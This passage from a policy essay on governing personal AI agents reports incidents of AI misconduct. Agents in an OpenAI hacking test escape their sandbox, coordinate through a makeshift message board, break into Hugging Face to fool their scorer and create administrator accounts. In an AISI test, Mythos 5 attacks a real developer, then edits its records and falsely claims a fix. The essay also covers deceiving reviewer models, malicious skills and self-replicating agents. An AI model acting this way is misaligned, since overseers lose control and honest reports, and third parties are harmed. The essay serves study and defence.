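The person approving also needs accurate information. Some agents in *Agents of Chaos* reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. If Marta sees only her agent's summary, "deposit for the usual hotel", she may approve a payment to a stranger. She needs to see the payee's name and the amount that the bank has on record.

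Having a second model handle approvals would save the principal time, but Smith and colleagues show that another agent can easily mislead it. They had agents send a reviewing agent requests that deserved rejection. Compared with giving no such instructions, telling the agents to deceive the reviewer raised approvals by 31 to 36 percentage points, depending on the method of analysis. Telling them to persuade it raised approvals by 18 to 19 points, and telling them to threaten it by 6 to 15. Reviewers that rejected a request after a threat usually identified the threat and disregarded it, but false claims often worked. Part of the increase may come from the test's design, because the instructed agents could try again after a rejection and the others could not. The reviewers were also mid-range models, such as GPT-5.4 mini, and a stronger one might do better.

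### Rules about counterparties

An owner can also decide in advance whom the agent may deal with. Reid and colleagues recommend a written policy that covers which counterparties are acceptable, how much may be at stake with each, what proof of identity they must show, and what behaviour should end the dealings. Marta might allow payments only through the marketplace and two railways, and let the agent ask anyone else for a price.

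Such a list would stop a payment to the unknown booking agent with forty fake endorsers, but not a message from a trusted hotel whose own agent someone had hijacked. The AgentWorm attack spreads through trusted contacts of this kind. Listing a platform also does little to control who posts on it. The marketplace may be on Marta's list, but anyone can write the reviews that her agent reads there.

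A self-spreading message spreads more slowly when each agent meets fewer others. Zhang, Wei and colleagues modelled an outbreak among 40,000 agents, in which owners cleaned up half of the infected agents in each round of contacts. The outbreak died out if each agent met one other per round, but persisted if each met two or more. The model assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts and is equally easy to infect, so the exact threshold is of little practical use. Stopping a real outbreak would also require halts across several platforms, which no single owner can order.

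### The most Marta could lose in a day

Suppose someone takes control of the booking agent. Under Marta's first arrangement, the card keeps its existing limit of 2,000 euros a month, and she must approve any payment above 500 euros. The thief can take the full 2,000 in four payments of 500 euros, none of which needs her approval.

The approval threshold did not reduce the loss, because the thief could split the payments. To make the threshold effective, Marta also has to limit how many payments can go through without her approval. If *C* is the most the card can spend in a day, *T* the approval threshold and *N* the number of payments allowed without approval, the largest loss she hasn't approved is the smaller of *C* and *N* × *T*.

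In a stricter arrangement, *C* is 600 euros, *T* is 150 euros and *N* is 2. The thief can then take 300 euros, or up to 600 if the thief also tricks Marta into approving a false booking.

| | First arrangement | Stricter arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Most the card can spend in a day | €2,000 | €600 |
| Approval needed above | €500 | €150 |
| Payments a day without approval | No limit | 2 |
| Largest loss without Marta's approval | €2,000 | €300 |
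| Largest loss if she approves a false booking | €2,000 | €600 |

The stricter arrangement also gives her a good chance of noticing the theft before the thief reaches the monthly limit, which at 300 euros a day would take until the seventh day.

These figures depend on how the bank enforces the rules. A hijacked agent won't ask for permission, so the bank or card company has to request Marta's approval itself. If the daily cap resets at midnight, a thief can spend one day's limit at 11:55 p.m. and the next day's ten minutes later, so a cap on any 24-hour period is safer. The figures cover only card spending. If a hotel lets the agent reserve 40 rooms and send the choir an invoice, the cancellation fee could exceed both caps.

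### Whether a limited agent is still worth having

The stricter arrangement would also have blocked the agent's best work, the night train for 40 singers. If tickets cost 50 euros each, buying them in four blocks of ten takes four payments of 500 euros, which would look the same as the theft on a bank statement. With a cap of 600 euros a day, the agent could buy only one block a day, and only after asking Marta.

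Owners have a point when they object that strict limits defeat the purpose of a general agent, because using an agent that must ask about everything is slower than doing the work oneself. According to Reid and colleagues, people used OpenClaw to check in to flights, deal with customer-service systems and manage their accounts, with no list of acceptable counterparties.

But an owner can limit the consequences of an agent's actions without narrowing its range of tasks. Marta's agent can read any hotel's website, compare offers, draft emails and prepare bookings without asking her. Only payments, passport numbers and changes to its own instructions need firm limits. If the choir makes five payments above 150 euros in a month, she makes five decisions, far fewer than the user who spent half an hour a day approving commands. Some protections require no daily attention. For example, Zhang, Wei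 and colleagues want OpenClaw to turn on the sandbox by default.

This reply is weaker for a company whose agent makes hundreds of purchases a day. People can't examine each one, and a cap high enough for normal business allows a large theft. Such a company may do better with several narrow agents, or with a general one limited to suppliers the company has contracts with.

Marta's case is easier because she rarely makes large purchases and knows in advance when she will. On the day of the train booking, she can raise the cap in her bank's app, which the agent can't access, approve the four payments, and lower the cap that evening.

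## Withdrawing a bad skill and stopping an agent that has spread

Marta can lower her card's limit in a minute, but that doesn't remove a harmful skill already in her agent's folder or stop a repair shop from reviving an old copy of the agent. Somebody then has to withdraw the skill, cancel the logins or switch the agent off, which gets harder as control over them is split among more people.

| What has to stop | Who can stop it | What may be left behind |
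|---|---|---|
| A skill | The registry can withdraw it, and each owner can delete it | Installed copies, stolen keys |
| A credential | The party that issued it | Services that accept it without asking the issuer |
| An agent on a known host | Whoever runs the host | Accounts, keys and files elsewhere |
| Copies on many hosts | Each host's operator, separately | Any copy that nobody finds |

### Recalling a skill

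The July 2026 campaign with 1.7 million installations took place on skills.sh, which belongs to the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs, whose security researchers found the campaign, dates its start to 2 July in *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. That day, an attacker set up a web address and a GitHub page imitating Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's code and skills. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, still identical to the genuine ones, and one was already listed with 2,264 installs. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide to seven folders, instructing agents to download and run a program that looked for passwords and keys in more than 100 places on the owner's computer and sent them to the attacker.

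The main file of each skill, SKILL.md, still described ordinary work, so someone who read only those files would have missed the attack. The harmful instruction was in the setup guide, which an agent opened only if it needed to install Paperclip. Other skills in the family directed agents to that guide.

The same person twice published similar malware on PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python software. Security researchers spotted the first package in under two hours and the second within an hour. The skills, however, stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious and appeared repeatedly on the site's trending list. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity Labs reporting them.

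The 1.7 million figure is the sum of the install counters for the whole family, so it may count one user many times. It also includes some installs made before 11 July, while the skills were still clean. Zenity Labs does not know how many people lost anything.

Removing the listings only stopped new installs. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that people who already had the skills remained at risk until they deleted them by hand. Copies may also survive in other repositories and catalogues. Deleting a skill doesn't recover stolen keys, so Zenity Labs advises owners to replace every key the agent could reach unless they can be sure the program didn't run.

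Registries could reach installed copies if harnesses cooperated. Reid and colleagues want registry operators to be able to withdraw a tool in a way that quickly reaches the software using it. A harness could, for example, check its installed skills against a list of withdrawn ones every day and refuse to load any that match. A list of hashes would catch an identical copy under another name but miss a copy with a single character changed. Attackers do return with variants. *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, by the security company Snyk, describes a ClawHub skill that posed as the registry's own tool. After that skill was removed on 3 February, Snyk found another with nearly the same name still available, with almost 100 installs.

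Agents that rewrite their skills make recalls even harder. If Hermes merged a bad skill with two good ones, the merged skill would not match anything on the list. Marta's three skills from outside the registry would not be on the list either.

A registry that could delete files from everyone's computer would be a tempting target for attackers, and an operator's mistake could break thousands of agents at once. Disabling the skill and notifying the owner seems a better default, because the owner can turn the skill back on.

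### Cancelling a credential

When Marta cancels her card, the bank refuses the next payment, because the shop's payment system checks with the bank each time. But a marketplace can check a signed credential without contacting the bank that issued it. This is fast and keeps the bank from learning where her agent shops, but the signature stays valid after the bank withdraws the credential. Reid and colleagues point out that there is no reliable way to announce a credential's cancellation unless a central provider stays in contact with everyone who might check it.

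The issuer can publish a list of cancelled credentials, but every service has to fetch the list regularly and decide what to do when it can't. If a service lets visitors in when it can't fetch the list, a thief has a reason to make the list unavailable.

Current decentralised systems mostly avoid the problem by making credentials expire quickly. A 24-hour credential stolen at a random moment works for another 12 hours on average. But an agent that runs all year then needs 365 renewals, or 8,760 if credentials last an hour, and the issuer has to be available for each one. Reid and colleagues judge that this works badly for long-running agents.

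Somebody also has to request each renewal. If Marta has to approve them, she will soon do so without looking. If the agent renews its own credential, it needs a longer-lasting secret to prove its identity to the issuer, and a thief who copies the host gets that secret too. Short lifetimes still help, because Marta then has to warn only the issuer, not every website. One compromise would be to make payment credentials last an hour and forum-posting credentials last a month.

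### Stopping agents on one company's computers

Whoever runs a known host can stop an agent there by ending the program, but may be slow to do so. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took more than three weeks after the first alarm to use that power on agents running on its own computers.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were meant to have no internet access and could fetch software only through an internal store called Artifactory. On 8 July they used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's live systems, ran their own commands on 41 of its server processes, took full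 control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part.

OpenAI let outside investigators spend six days at the company examining the agents' records on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent over 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board in Artifactory. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. Their recorded reasoning shows that they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them and expected Hugging Face's data to reveal how it worked.

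| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory to exchange messages. The staff on call decide that the test can continue. |
| 5 July | After the agents' activity crashes Artifactory, staff discover that agents had taken administrator control. They take it offline and cancel the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume. |
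| 8 July | Agents reach the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it. |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI reveals unusual activity in its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events, informs Hugging Face and blocks ExploitGym from running. |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down the research model's whole family and locked its weights. |
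| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more version from the same family. |

The delay came mostly from people not understanding what they were seeing. OpenAI says that in early July the incident response leaders did not yet see how much the agents were communicating. After the company decided to stop everything, it still needed nine days to find the last version of the model on its own computers.

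The agents also left behind accounts and keys that outlasted them. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to make themselves administrators again. The next day, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An operator can't be sure that its alarms still work if agents can read those credentials.

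Two things held the attack back before OpenAI understood it. The Citizen's *Rogue AI models exploited zero-day flaw to hack Hugging Face, OpenAI reveals* reports that Hugging Face's own security team and agents detected and stopped the activity on its systems. Wijk and colleagues found that attack messages dropped significantly after many agents, including the main coordinators, reached the end of their runs by the morning of 12 July. A time limit on each run stops agents even if nobody has noticed a problem.

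The agents in this incident did not replicate themselves. In Hyperdimensional, Ball stresses that they did not copy their weights or try to obtain other computers to run on, steps one would expect from agents trying to survive a shutdown. The weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware, where someone could have shut the agents down. As part of its tests, OpenAI itself launched the additional agents that joined on 10 and 11 July. Some agents crashed or ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to keep running. The attack did grow in another way, because each new agent that found the message board learned what earlier agents had discovered.

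Axios reports that two other companies, Anthropic and Meta, have said their models hacked real systems during testing. Writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last.

### Halting several platforms at once

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies had only two sets of records to compare, but it took them until 20 July to find that stolen credentials in OpenAI's investigation matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. Tracing a harmful message among OpenClaw agents might require records from a forum, two marketplaces, several chat services and thousands of home computers.

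Reid and colleagues argue that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through infrastructure many agents share. They look to arrangements that already work elsewhere. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too far. Software registries can roll back a package to an earlier version, and computer emergency response teams coordinate companies' responses to attacks. For agents, a halt would have to cover several platforms, and a rollback would have to cover registries with different owners. No standards body has brought the operators together to arrange this.

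Rollback needs an agreed last good version, and the Paperclip case shows that choosing one can be difficult. Going back to 10 July would have restored harmless instructions, but the impostor would still have controlled the skills and could have changed them again the next day. Registries would need to agree on which publishers to exclude as well as which files to restore.

The law is another obstacle. Suppose a marketplace suspects that a self-spreading message has reached its visitors and blocks all agents for six hours on a Friday. Marta's choir loses a group fare and a hotel loses a weekend's bookings. If the suspicion was wrong, both may want compensation, and Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal protection the operator would have. An operator that waits for proof risks a worse outbreak, but it would be hard to show that the delay caused a particular loss.

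Legislators could protect operators who halt an agent in good faith, if they act on agreed evidence, restore service within a set time and publish their reasons. Without such conditions, a platform could shut out a competitor's agents and claim there was an emergency. Operators could also start with milder steps, such as pausing new skill installations or payments to new recipients, which would disrupt honest users less if the alarm was false.

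### Agents that pay for themselves

Every method described so far for stopping an agent relies on someone who controls or pays for its host. Qu and colleagues analyse the case where nobody does. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can obtain and spend the resources it needs to keep running, and can plan and act online, without continuing human participation. They describe four levels of progress towards such an agent.

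| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computers that a person supplies | Ending the program or cancelling its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Earn at least what it costs to run, and buy its own services | Shutting down its host or account, however much money it has |
| 3. Replicating | Start copies on new hosts and pass on its keys and memory | Removing copies faster than new ones start |
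| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Rewrite its strategies, tools and code when conditions change | Removing copies faster than new ones start, while the agent adapts to each countermeasure |

Marta's agent is at level 1. To reach level 2, an agent needs *E*[*R*] ≥ *C*, where *E*[*R*] is its expected revenue over some period and *C* is the total cost of model use, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model maker's estimate that running an agent on its model costs about a dollar an hour. At that rate, running around the clock would cost $168 a week, leaving about $32 of the $200 for all other costs. The blogging agent may well have used a different model and run for fewer hours, so this only shows how thin the margin could be.

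Much of the evidence that agents cannot support themselves is old. In the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, leading agents completed only about 2.5 percent of the projects to an acceptable standard. Models have improved greatly since, and agents that could coordinate an attack on Hugging Face for several days can presumably do more paid work than that score suggests. In September 2026 Ball thought the best systems might already have the necessary abilities, but he wrote about truly sovereign agents as something in the future.

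Ability does not guarantee a profit, and in April Qu and colleagues found no comprehensive test that measured agents' earnings and costs together. The closest existing examples of agents that support themselves are on blockchains. On Spore.fun, a system started in 2024, agents hold their own digital wallets, issue tokens to cover their running costs, and create successors. Qu and colleagues consider agents like these fragile because most depend on a single source of income, typically novelty coins. Neither they nor Ball identifies an agent that has covered its costs for long through ordinary work.

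### When copies outrun takedowns

The second condition, for level 3, is that new copies start faster than hosts remove them. If each copy starts *s* new ones a day and hosts remove a fraction *d* of copies a day, then *N*₀ copies become, on average, *N*₀e^((*s* − *d*)*t*) after *t* days. Suppose there are 10 copies, and each starts 0.3 new ones a day.

| Day | Copies if hosts remove 0.2 per copy per day | Copies if hosts remove 0.4 per copy per day |
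|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 27 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 74 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 201 | 0.5 |

These figures are averages. If copies start and stop independently, the shrinking line has about an 88 percent chance of dying out by day 30, and the growing line has about a 2 percent chance of ever dying out. If hosts don't reach the higher rate until day 30, the average number of copies takes another 53 days to fall to one, compared with 23 days if they start at that rate immediately.

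The model leaves out running costs and income. At a dollar an hour each, 201 copies cost about $4,800 a day. If all the work they can find pays $1,000 a day, it supports only 41 of them, however fast they can start new ones. Ball expects self-sovereign agents to compete for online piecework until it pays barely enough to keep them running, which would reduce the number of copies it could support.

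The takedown rate is also unlikely to stay constant. Two hundred copies are easier to notice than ten, and a cloud company that finds one can look for others with the same code or payment account. But copies might spread across countries or learn to avoid whatever got earlier copies removed. Hu and Fangting note that a blockchain agent that runs out of money is only frozen. Anyone can revive it by adding funds, so a count of running copies can miss some that will return.

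Stopping replication may therefore depend as much on cutting off supplies as on finding copies. A company that rents out its model over the internet can refuse to serve an agent. An agent using an open model can switch suppliers, some of which accept cryptocurrency and do not require an account. Qu and colleagues describe agents that all draw on one wallet, whose developer can cut them off by withdrawing the money. Agents with independent wallets are harder to stop. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because they are profitable.

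Companies can also reduce the chance that their own agents get this far. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting the number of copies, computing resources and total spending, and using a model too weak to replicate on its own. They warn that copies a company believes it has shut down could keep acting in ways that others trace back to the company.

### Agents that outlive their principals

If Marta dies and nobody notices her agent, it will probably stop when her card expires and the server company closes the account. An agent with its own money on a blockchain has no such end date. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) calls an agent "feral" when its owner has died, lost the keys or belonged to an organisation that has dissolved. Nothing on the blockchain records the change. The agent keeps trading, but nobody corrects it when its behaviour drifts.

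One proposal is a deliberately fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every blockchain agent to have a human owner and a named heir. The proposal also describes ways to exploit the standard. A thief could bribe witnesses to declare an owner dead and take over the agent. Worse, a rule that transfers a valuable agent on its owner's death gives somebody a reason to kill the owner. In the last attack, an agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf and inherits itself by naming the resulting fake person as its heir. Strengthening the identity checks makes a fake identity more valuable.

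Hu and Fangting therefore expect control to move to the places where such agents meet the rest of the economy. Issuers of digital currencies can freeze the agents' funds, websites can stop listing them, and data services can refuse their requests. The agents might still exist but could do little. Because this future is imagined, it shows ways the rules could fail but gives no evidence of how often they would.

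Some people might want an agent that nobody can stop. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) invite website visitors to design an agent that would carry out their wishes after death. The site only drafts and simulates the agents. One participant wanted an agent to maintain and retouch their social media photos forever, and another wanted one to keep making amends for past wrongs.

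Wills have always relied on living people, who can refuse. Hu and Long give the example of Franz Kafka, who asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. Brod refused, and *The Trial* survived, but an unstoppable agent would have burned the manuscripts. Their design lets a person agree in advance to a way of ending the agent, and there seems to be no good reason to leave that out of an agent meant to run for centuries.

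### Whether to ban self-sovereign agents

Ball would rather identify these agents than ban them, since he expects a ban to push them into crime. He compares banning them to the War on Drugs, which in his view made the harms of drugs worse. He thinks nobody can prevent such agents from arriving, because the abilities that make agents useful also let them support themselves, and no country can impose good alignment on every developer. Some well-resourced people have told him they intend to release swarms of these agents, as performance art or because they believe software can't be unsafe.

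Qu and colleagues share much of his pessimism. They expect control by cloud companies and governments to make self-sovereign agents rarer but not eliminate them. They also expect liability to deter law-abiding developers more than anonymous ones. But they favour preventive measures, such as watching for unusual automated purchases of computing power, making fully automated participation more expensive, and checking that participants in sensitive settings are human. They think even a few agents could matter a great deal, as early malware did.

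The claim that releases are inevitable is a weaker argument against a ban than it first appears. In the replication model, hosts can stop the spread without preventing every release, as long as they remove copies faster than new ones start. A ban could help by obliging hosts and payment companies to act. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because drug laws deal with demand from people who already exist, whereas a ban on release could act before there is any agent to push into crime. A reader commenting on Ball's essay objected that people at AI companies keep calling the danger inevitable and say they can stop only if someone else makes them.

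Ball could reply that the developers most likely to ignore a ban are also the most dangerous, so the agents that remained would be the worst ones. But if, as he forecasts, honest work pays only enough to keep an agent running and crime pays much more, allowing agents to work honestly will not keep profit-seeking ones out of crime. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built for harmless purposes may drift into illegal work for this reason. Ball proposes blacklisting criminal agents, but hosts and payment companies would then have to recognise and refuse particular agents, which is most of what enforcing a ban requires.

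The remaining disagreement is about an agent that has an identifier and obeys the law but has no owner. Ball would let it trade. A legislature could instead ban releasing any agent without a working means of stopping it, and still require identifiers for the agents that appear anyway. At present the ban seems better, because there are few, if any, honest self-sovereign agents that it would put out of business. Legislators can also relax the ban later, whereas nobody may be able to recall agents that have already spread. If the people who told Ball about their plans are determined and careful, the ban would not stop them, but it would give a cloud company that found their first ten copies a clear reason to remove those copies immediately.

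## Tracing harm and deciding who is responsible

After a harmful agent is removed, the people it cheated still have to find out what it did, on whose behalf, and who owes them money. If the agent has changed hosts and learned new skills, the people who hold the evidence may never have dealt with one another, and some of them delete their records after a few weeks.

An investigation has five steps, and each needs different records.

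| Step | Records needed | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the logs | Session records and a copy of the workspace as it was that day | The owner, or the company that rents out the host |
| Match each action to one agent | Account activity, login times and network addresses | Platforms and the host |
| Rebuild the chain of delegation | Instructions, spending limits, approvals and messages to other agents | The owner, the card company, other agents' owners |
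| Find the cause | The skills, memories and web pages the agent had read, in that day's versions | The owner, registries, website operators |
| Ask who could have prevented it | Settings, scan results, warnings and complaints | All of them |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) went through these steps after a test in July 2026. It ran the agents and held their transcripts, an advantage few victims will have.

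### Securing the logs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of seven models on hacking challenges in simulated networks. AISI left the agents' internet access on and switched off the model makers' filters against hacking. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub and invented people to vouch for it. AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour.

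An owner should do much the same: stop the agent without deleting anything, then copy its session records and workspace before anyone restarts it. On a rented server, closing the account may destroy the evidence. Logs from a temporary sandbox have to be stored outside it, or they will be deleted with it.

Records also have to be kept where the agent can't change them. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent replaced the harmful part with a new variant while claiming to have fixed an accident. Anyone who looked only at GitHub afterwards could have been misled, but AISI had its own transcripts. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. An owner who cleans up this way should first save copies of what they remove.

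Even a careful company can overlook some of its logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts, which found three cases of Claude models getting into strangers' systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude's review of those found no further case of similar severity.

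Transcripts also contain private information about bystanders. AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers on each side read the July transcripts in full and gave a larger group redacted versions. Parties to a lawsuit could use a similar arrangement.

### Matching actions to agents

AISI scanned all 122 runs automatically, had experts read transcripts, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

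GitHub could not have worked this out from its accounts. One agent had created several accounts, and in another run, iTnews reports, an agent published its GitHub login for other agents on the same test, and later ones used it. To attribute a post, an investigator therefore has to find the transcript in which an agent sent that text at that time. Without transcripts, the best clue may be a network address. It can also help tell apart two copies of a ported agent, because they usually connect from different places.

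### Rebuilding the chain of delegation

In AISI's case, the chain began with a task to find a protected piece of data in the simulated network. Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without leaving the intended scope. This mistake does not fully explain what happened, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone. It had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

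One agent then left written instructions for others on how to reuse its accounts, so the chain branched. An owner's records should therefore show the source and content of each instruction, or a stranger's note may be mistaken for the owner's order.

### Finding the cause by replaying the run

Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", which suggested that it took them for characters in the exercise. If that mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

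When a long transcript no longer fits into a model's input, the harness replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, so that it could not harm anyone. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every trial, even with all 16 additions. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 trials.

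Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model was probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", finding excuses to carry on with its task. It often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects contain one too. The choice of model also mattered. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic reran the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 percent of the time and three other models between 0 and 13 percent.

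These experiments suggest that an owner should not rely only on an agent's explanation of why it did something, because that explanation may not match what it would do in the same situation again. Logs of its reasoning can also mislead. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents, because the model's bad excuses would have made its actions look acceptable.

An agent that knows it is in a replay may behave differently from how it did in the original incident, and this problem may grow. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised simulations too often. In a related test, it stated in 89 percent of runs that its tools' results were made up.

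### Who could have prevented it

AISI puts much of the blame on its own choices. It allowed internet access as standard, had no live monitoring of the test, and did not revisit those decisions quickly enough as models improved. A maintainer limited the damage by refusing the code, as did a member of the public who suspected it and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

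Anyone who repeats this set-up will now find it hard to argue that the outcome was unforeseeable. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of eight models at least occasionally tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and the other four in 8 percent or fewer.

### Marta's false booking

Suppose Marta moved her agent in June the hurried way, with every skill and key. In September, the web page to which the forum skill directs the agent recommends a new booking service for groups. The agent pays the service 1,920 euros in four instalments for 20 rooms that do not exist. It also cancels the choir's real reservation, and the hotel charges 800 euros for the late cancellation.

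Marta stops the agent and copies its files. The bank's records show who received the money, and the session log shows that the agent had read the page ten minutes earlier. The log also contains the text the agent read, which matters because the page has since changed. Her old computer is still broken, so the other copy of the agent can't have made the payment. Then she notices that the importer left out AGENTS.md, which contained her rule that the agent ask before any non-refundable payment.

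The cause could be the skill, the missing rule or both. A friend replays the morning 20 times for each possibility, with a copy of the workspace, the saved page and a dummy card. The results here are invented.

| Workspace used in the replay | Replays in which the agent paid |
|---|---|
| As it was on the day | 17 of 20 |
| Forum skill removed | 1 of 20 |
| AGENTS.md restored | 2 of 20 |
| Both changes | 0 of 20 |

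Let *p*₁ be the share of replays with a payment when a suspected cause is present, and *p*₀ the share when it is absent. If the suspected cause never prevents a payment, the chance that the actual payment depended on it is at least 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁. Some American courts have reasoned this way about whether a chemical made someone ill. The formula gives 1 − 1/17, or 94 percent, for the skill and 1 − 2/17, or 88 percent, for the missing rule. These add up to more than 100 percent because the payment usually needed both, so the formula can't divide the loss between a dishonest stranger and an importer's default setting.

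### European product liability

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It replaces a 1985 law and explicitly covers software. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction to the text made that date a day earlier than first written. Older products stay under the old rules, but according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update after the changeover may bring them under the new ones. A harness whose makers update it every few weeks could soon come under the new rules this way.

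The directive makes a victim's investigation easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but excessively difficult to prove because the technology is complex.

Courts must also consider how a product changes after sale. The European Commission's 2022 draft, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, mentioned a product's ability "to continue to learn after deployment". The final directive adds the ability to acquire new features. This addition suits agents, because an agent that saves a skill gains a feature even though its model's weights stay the same. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that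 behaviour causes.

None of this would get Marta her money back, because the directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted private data, and leaves purely financial loss to national law. *Liability for defective products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, specifies damage to natural persons, which also rules out a claim by the hotel company. Marta might have had a claim if the agent had wiped her family photographs.

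### Why learned skills fit the rules badly

The directive treats software as a product but not information, such as the content of an e-book. A SKILL.md file could count as either, because it is written like a manual but works like a program. Even if it counts as software, the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would cover many skills that hobbyists share.

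A victim could instead claim against the harness's manufacturer. The manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, but not if the defect lies in software within its control. That includes other people's software if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it. But according to the preamble, merely making it technically possible to add such software is not consent, so a skill from a forum is probably outside the manufacturer's control.

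A skill that the agent wrote for itself has no outside author and was produced by the manufacturer's own program, so the case against the manufacturer is stronger than if the agent had copied the same bad procedure from a stranger. The victim's loss is the same either way. If Hermes Agent later merges a skill it wrote with one it copied, a court would have to decide which part caused the harm.

Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* explains that the new definition of "manufacturer" also includes third-party developers who make unauthorised substantial modifications to software. A company that adds its own skills to OpenClaw and sells the result as an office assistant could count as a manufacturer, but Marta, who changed her agent only for the choir's use, probably would not.

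### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act mainly sets requirements that systems must meet before anyone is harmed. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk AI. A change to the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed also counts. A high-risk system then needs a new assessment, and anyone other than the provider who made the change takes over the provider's duties. The rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet, will cover AI that sorts job applicants, for example, but not an agent that books hotels.

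Suppose a recruitment agent writes itself a skill that rejects applicants with gaps in their careers. The Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. The provider may have documented that the agent writes skills, but it can't have described a skill that did not yet exist. It is also unclear who made the change, because the provider built the learning feature, the employer left it on, and nobody at either company wrote the skill. The definition also makes it easy to judge each change separately, so an agent could acquire fifty small skills that each seem to leave its compliance intact but together make it a different system.

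The Act will help investigators because it requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The companies that provide and use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. No similar duty applies to agents that are not high-risk, such as a choir's booking agent.

### Agency, negligence and platform law in the United States

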